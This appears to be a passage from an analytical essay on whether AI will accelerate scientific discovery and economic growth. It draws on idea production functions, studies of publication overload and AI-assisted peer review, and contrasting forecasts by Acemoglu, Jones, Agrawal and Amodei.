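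Journals can shorten the queue by rejecting more papers without review. If the office receives 95 papers and immediately rejects a tenth of them, the average time for the rest falls from six days to about two. But editors making quick decisions are likely to rely on familiar topics and well-known names, so an unusual paper has less chance of reaching a reviewer.

### Could more papers mean slower progress?

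Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this kind of overload has been holding back science for decades. In *Could AI slow science?*, they point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while measures of progress stayed flat or fell. They call this the production-progress paradox. They compare what AI companies are doing to adding lanes to a highway when the traffic jam starts at a toll booth.

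Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies partly on scientists' limited attention. A scientist who can read 200 papers a year covers 10% of a field that publishes 2,000 and 5% of one that publishes 4,000. They cite work by Chu and Evans, who found that in large fields attention concentrates on papers that are already famous, so new ideas rarely become widely known. Universities make this worse by counting papers, because a researcher can publish several safe studies in the time one risky project takes.

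They also expect AI to spread errors. Before chatbots arrived, machine learning had already led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI found no clinically useful tools. Other researchers often can't find such mistakes, because reviewers seldom examine code and authors seldom share it. Authors promised to share data and code in 1,800 biomedical papers, but shared neither for 93% of them.

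A longer-term worry is that accurate predictions can keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements well by adding more small circles to their orbits. The Sun-centred model eventually replaced theirs because it explained the movements more simply, but training an AI system only for accuracy would not have rewarded that simplicity.

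The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the argument built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that every measure of progress has flaws. One citation-based measure, for example, does not count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive. Even if progress has slowed, the growth in the number of papers may not be the cause. The remaining discoveries may be harder to make, although Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains only part of the slowdown, because new tools and fields keep opening up easier problems.

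Publication records support some of their case. Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints and reported in *Science* in December 2025 that scientists who started writing with LLMs produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on field and background. Among LLM-assisted papers, complex writing became a sign of worse work instead of better, so editors lost a quick way to screen submissions. However, LLM users cited a wider range of work, including newer and less famous papers, which is the opposite of what the attention argument predicts.

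*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. More ambitious researchers may have adopted AI first, so AI did not necessarily cause the extra papers. Much of the data predates ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant training a specialised model on a large dataset, which would draw people to topics with plenty of data.

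The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about attention. Mathematicians clearly did more than produce extra papers when they proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and dozens of other long-open problems. But they had spent decades agreeing on which problems mattered, so they already knew the solutions deserved attention. Most sciences have no such agreed list of problems. A thousand AI-assisted studies of different genes would have to compete for readers, and the argument would apply to them much more strongly.

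### Biomedicine and tools nobody has time to learn

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers what would limit AI's effect on research, and all eight rated the community's ability to adopt new tools as at least a moderate limit. The researchers also thought a large speedup in preparing, reviewing and publishing manuscripts was plausible. If they are right about both, papers will come out much faster than laboratories can change how they work.

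Eight people are too few to establish much. Even if they had been chosen at random, their unanimous agreement would be statistically compatible with as few as 63% of senior biomedical researchers sharing their view. They weren't, and people who have led large laboratories may be more aware than younger scientists of how slowly colleagues adopt new methods. The question was also about tools, and a laboratory may take years to adopt a new instrument but can read an important paper the day it appears.

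### Can AI review what AI writes?

Some institutions have responded by restricting what people can submit. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, the main preprint site for physics, mathematics and computing, stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. LLMs had made such papers easy to produce, and the site's volunteers could not keep up. The rule saves the volunteers time but passes the work on to journals and conferences, which are also short of reviewers.

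The alternative is to increase reviewing capacity with AI. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite studies in which AI feedback was close to that of human reviewers and editors found it accurate enough to help. AI systems could find several, but not all, of the mathematical and conceptual errors in papers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to look for mistakes in published research.

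The best evidence comes from a trial at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) had an AI system comment on about 20,000 randomly selected reviews, pointing out vague or mistaken criticism. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. This suggests that AI can improve human reviews, but it does not show that a conference can manage with fewer reviewers, because revising a review takes extra time.

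AI could save more time by identifying which papers people need to examine closely. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and an AI checker flags 80% of those papers along with 10% of the sound ones. It flags 135 papers in total, 40 of which contain a serious error. Reviewers who concentrate on the flagged papers have far less to read, but they miss ten flawed ones.

An AI checker is more likely to catch errors in a paper if it makes different mistakes from the AI that helped write it. If both use the same model, an error that the writing assistant missed may also get past the checker. Bao and colleagues found that models rated AI-generated hypotheses much more favourably than scientists' own, so an AI reviewer might also be too generous to AI-written papers. Lean avoids this problem in mathematics because it applies the same fixed rules to every proof, whichever model wrote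 it.

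## What faster research implies for discovery across science

Amdahl's law describes the speed of one project. A field's progress also depends on how many projects its researchers run and how much each one adds to what they know. Economists who study long-run growth put these together in an idea production function, a formula that relates the growth of knowledge to research effort:

g = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

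Here g is the growth rate of knowledge, A is a field's stock of knowledge, and δ is a constant for general research productivity. S is effective research effort, the number of researchers multiplied by how much each gets done, so a researcher whom AI makes twice as productive counts as two. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people who join a field partly duplicate one another's work. β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

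In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. But the US economy has grown by about 2% a year for 200 years despite huge increases in research spending, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. To fit this pattern, Charles Jones proposed a version in 1995 with β above zero.

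### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated research productivity by dividing an industry's growth rate by the number of researchers behind it. The density of transistors on computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises two of their other cases. Yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose 6- to 24-fold. Across the US economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

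Dividing by the number of researchers amounts to assuming that λ is 1. If λ were 0.75, 18 times as many chip researchers would do only 8.7 times as much useful research, and their productivity would have fallen by a factor of 8.7 instead of 18. The rest of the apparent decline would be due to duplicated work.

The measure is also demanding, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) note in their book chapter *AI in Science* (not the Google and MIT study of the same name). Productivity counts as constant only if the same number of researchers keep producing the same percentage growth. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 would have raised chip density about three-millionfold. Even with more researchers sharing the work, each one in 2014 was therefore adding over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971, yet the measure counts this as a fall in productivity. It is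 still the relevant measure for economic growth, because living standards are usually compared in percentages too.

A bigger problem is that we can't tell from growth rates whether people are failing to find ideas or failing to use them. Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who keep developing better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and the breeders would look unproductive.

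Fort and colleagues tried to separate the two by linking census records of US firms to their patents from 1977 onwards. Patents per dollar of research and development (R&D) rose. When a firm increased its R&D spending by 1%, its patents increased by about 0.26% at first and 0.48% by 2016. The relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but other factors held growth back, especially after 2002. An article in Asterisk suggests that markets may have become worse at rewarding the most productive firms.

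Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more and may be getting harder to find. This is a serious limitation for forecasting science, because scientists don't patent theorems or explanations of how cells age. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) offers another explanation for manufacturing, where R&D has become more effective but its results become obsolete sooner, so a firm can make good discoveries and keep less of the benefit.

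Clancy, who reviewed this debate for the OECD, found considerable agreement about what the data show. The dispute is mostly about the cause. If good ideas are running out, AI has to do more and more research to keep progress going. If the cause is in how markets work, AI could produce many more discoveries without raising economic growth much.

Evidence from economics suggests that research topics run out. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of publications rose and then declined, but the field's total output kept growing. If other sciences are similar, AI that only speeds up work on existing topics will exhaust them sooner, and lasting gains will depend on opening new ones.

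### How long a boost lasts

Suppose λ is 0.75, a plausible but not well-established value. If AI raises effective effort by 20%, knowledge at first grows 1.2^0.75 ≈ 1.15 times as fast. With ten times the effort, it grows 10^0.75 ≈ 5.6 times as fast.

AI's effort may contribute less than this. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that leading models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. A thousand agents that share blind spots will duplicate more work than a thousand people with different training. If λ were 0.48, the latest figure for patents within firms, ten times the effort would make knowledge grow only three times as fast. The 0.48 estimate is only a rough guide because it leaves out duplication between firms and the spread of ideas from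 one firm to another.

The gain also fades. Faster growth adds to A, the stock of knowledge, and the remaining ideas get harder to find. Growth holds steady only when rising effort exactly makes up for this:

λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of knowledge

A single jump in effort does not change the growth rate of effort, so it cannot change the long-run growth rate of knowledge. The table starts from a field in this steady state, with effort growing by 4% a year, and shows how fast knowledge grows after a sudden jump, as a multiple of its usual rate. (The value of β affects the usual rate but not these multiples.)

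| Years after the jump | 20% more effort | Ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.2 |

The field keeps the extra knowledge even after growth returns to normal. Its eventual lead is the time ordinary growth would have needed to raise effort by the same amount. At 4% a year, effort takes about 59 years to grow tenfold, so a tenfold jump eventually puts the field about 59 years ahead.

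The 4% is roughly the historical rate, since research effort has increased 20-fold since the 1930s. At that rate, ordinary growth would take less than four years to match a one-off rise of 15% in all research effort, the middle of the range that Epoch AI predicted for desk work.

If better AI added 4% to effective effort every year, on top of the usual 4%, the long-run growth rate of knowledge would double. The usual 4% can't last forever, because the number of researchers can't permanently grow faster than the population, so AI may eventually be needed just to keep knowledge growing at its present rate.

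All of this assumes that time saved by individual scientists becomes useful effort for the whole field. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that the evidence for individual gains is good, but that nobody has yet shown that the research system as a whole is accelerating. That was a reasonable reading of publication records, where more papers have not clearly meant more progress, but it is hard to deny that mathematics is accelerating in autumn 2026.

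### From half a percent to a compressed century

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.55%, and GDP by at most 0.9%. The estimate covers AI doing existing tasks more cheaply. Acemoglu left out AI's effect on science because, he wrote, large advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame".

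Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that if many of the gains arrive in years 10 to 15, Acemoglu's ten-year estimate is misleading even if it is literally correct. That is a fair criticism of using the estimate to judge AI's overall importance, but it has less force for 2030, only six years after Acemoglu wrote. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can change a science within the ten years. They don't show that this will raise productivity by 2034, and Acemoglu's estimate depends on whether it does.

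Jones took almost the opposite approach in a 2024 thought experiment, asking how much risk would be worth taking if AI inventors raised economic growth to something like 10% a year. Agrawal and colleagues note that his later work is much more restrained. In a 2026 model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, the tasks that improve most slowly limit the gains from all the others, so automation leaves output only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Jones also calculates that if AI did all cognitive work, which makes up about a third of GDP, in unlimited quantities, output would rise by only 50%, the same result Amdahl's law gives when p is one third.

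Agrawal and colleagues take a position between the extremes. They split research productivity into four stages and multiply them:

research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

The stages of drug discovery are noticing a problem worth solving, finding an approach, proposing particular molecules and testing them. AI helps most with designs, such as the proposed molecules, because it can search far more combinations than people can. The team thinks AI could have transformational effects, meaning something like a doubling of economic growth from 2% to 4% a year, but gives no date.

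Their forecast depends on human judgement remaining hard for AI for about ten years, but their model implies faster progress than that suggests. It multiplies the productivity of each stage, so making design ten times as productive makes research ten times as productive, even if testing does not improve. This works for success rates, until they reach 100%, but not for the time each stage takes. The model also follows Romer in setting β to zero, so a single improvement in AI would raise the growth rate permanently, whereas in the table the effect fades.

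Dario Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years is the boldest, but the period begins only once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei wrote in 2024 that this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. Even if the period began at the end of 2026, it would end between 2031 and 2036, so the forecast can't be fully tested by 2030.

The idea production function gives a rough estimate of how much effort this would take. The calculations in the table keep λ at 0.75 and ordinary effort growth at 4% a year, and assume the extra effort arrives all at once.

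| Progress in biology | Average speed | Effort needed if the gain did not fade | Effort needed if it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years in 10 | 5 times | 9 times | 21 times |
| 50 years in 5 | 10 times | 22 times | 60 times |
| 100 years in 10 | 10 times | 22 times | 210 times |
| 100 years in 5 | 20 times | 54 times | 580 times |

AI companies could plausibly supply 21 times as much desk work. But research effort in biology also includes experiments, and laboratories can't easily run 21 times as many, let alone 580 times as many.

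Amodei would reply that effort is the wrong thing to measure. *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a set of notes on his essay, quotes the argument that a tiny number of researchers make the important discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than random search. If so, a million very able AI researchers might find methods that make most of today's experiments unnecessary. This would raise δ as well as S in the formula. The forecast therefore depends on intelligence being the scarce input. The success of a few scientists is some evidence for this, though they often have the best-equipped laboratories too.

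The notes also quote Amodei as open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require progress at least 100 times as fast as usual, so his doubt must be about how soon the acceleration can start, since even brilliant researchers have to build equipment and wait for their first results.

More technical knowledge of AI would not settle these disagreements. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly differ in their assumptions about the time frame and the usual course of technological change. That seems right for Acemoglu and Amodei, who could agree on everything today's models can do and still make very different forecasts for the next decade.

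### When AI speeds up AI research

AI research might escape the fading because its product is also one of its inputs. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, S rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes:

g = δ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each advance makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows as before. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that runaway progress would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input.

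AI research needs computation for experiments as well as labour. Epoch AI points out that this computation and the efficiency of AI software had both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that one helps to drive the other. How much the need for computation limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is below 1, no amount of labour can make up for a fixed supply of computation.

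Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation in AI research. In US manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research had the same value, and labour and computation started out equally important, unlimited labour alone would make research at most about five times as productive. Cotra's square-root model of AI research has an elasticity of exactly 1 and therefore no ceiling, although its returns diminish quickly. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is consistent with both models, because it is well below the fivefold ceiling.

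Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. A LessWrong commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* replies that this gives no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best humans. This is a good objection, because diminishing returns can slow progress without stopping it at any particular level, including the human level.

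Forecasters have been misled by self-reinforcing trends before. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling rate of coal extraction to human thought and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Even if AI research keeps accelerating, other sciences will benefit only to the extent that AI can do their work. Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. That list dates from 2025, and agents have since become much better at using software and finishing long projects, so six is probably too low now. But the list also includes physical work, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. Runaway progress in AI research would therefore raise effective research effort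 in mathematics almost immediately, while biology would still be limited by laboratory space.

### From a discovery to its use

A discovery adds to knowledge as soon as other researchers can rely on it, but it adds to the economy only when people use it. Somebody first has to turn it into a product, produce it at scale and persuade customers to buy it. A faster algorithm can reach millions of users in a software update, but a new battery material needs a factory. Epoch AI expects advances in basic biology to take several years to affect drug development, and patients would benefit later still.

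If AI doubled the pace of discovery at the start of 2027 and discoveries took ten years to come into use, the newest discoveries in use in 2030 would date from 2020. The doubling would not appear in productivity figures until 2037.

Formal research also contributes less to productivity growth than many people assume. Epoch AI's estimate for the United States uses the years from 1988 to 2022, when output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year:

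- Private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.
- Public R&D contributed about another 0.2 points. Governments spend much less than companies, but their research seems to bring larger benefits to everyone else.
- The other 1.5 points came from more capital per worker, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge, among other things.

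Research therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points of productivity growth, or about a fifth. If AI made research 15% more productive and all the benefits came at once, productivity growth would rise from 1.9% to 1.96%, which economists would struggle to detect. If AI made research 5.6 times as productive, productivity growth would rise to about 3.7%, a historic change, but it would stay there only as long as research remained that productive.

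Epoch AI concludes that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. Competitors also learn from a company's research, so the company captures only part of its value and has another reason to use AI elsewhere first.

The one-fifth estimate probably understates how much growth depends on research in the long run. About half of the growth in output per hour came from extra capital, but much of that capital consists of machines that had to be invented first. In Romer's model, physical capital embodies ideas, so without new ideas, investment would eventually stop producing growth. Epoch AI considers a version of this objection and argues that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that a 10% increase in R&D would raise output by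 about 3%, compared with about 6% for a 10% increase in labour.

Productivity figures also leave out much of what people want from science. A treatment that gave retired people five more healthy years would hardly change output per hour of work, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't change it at all.
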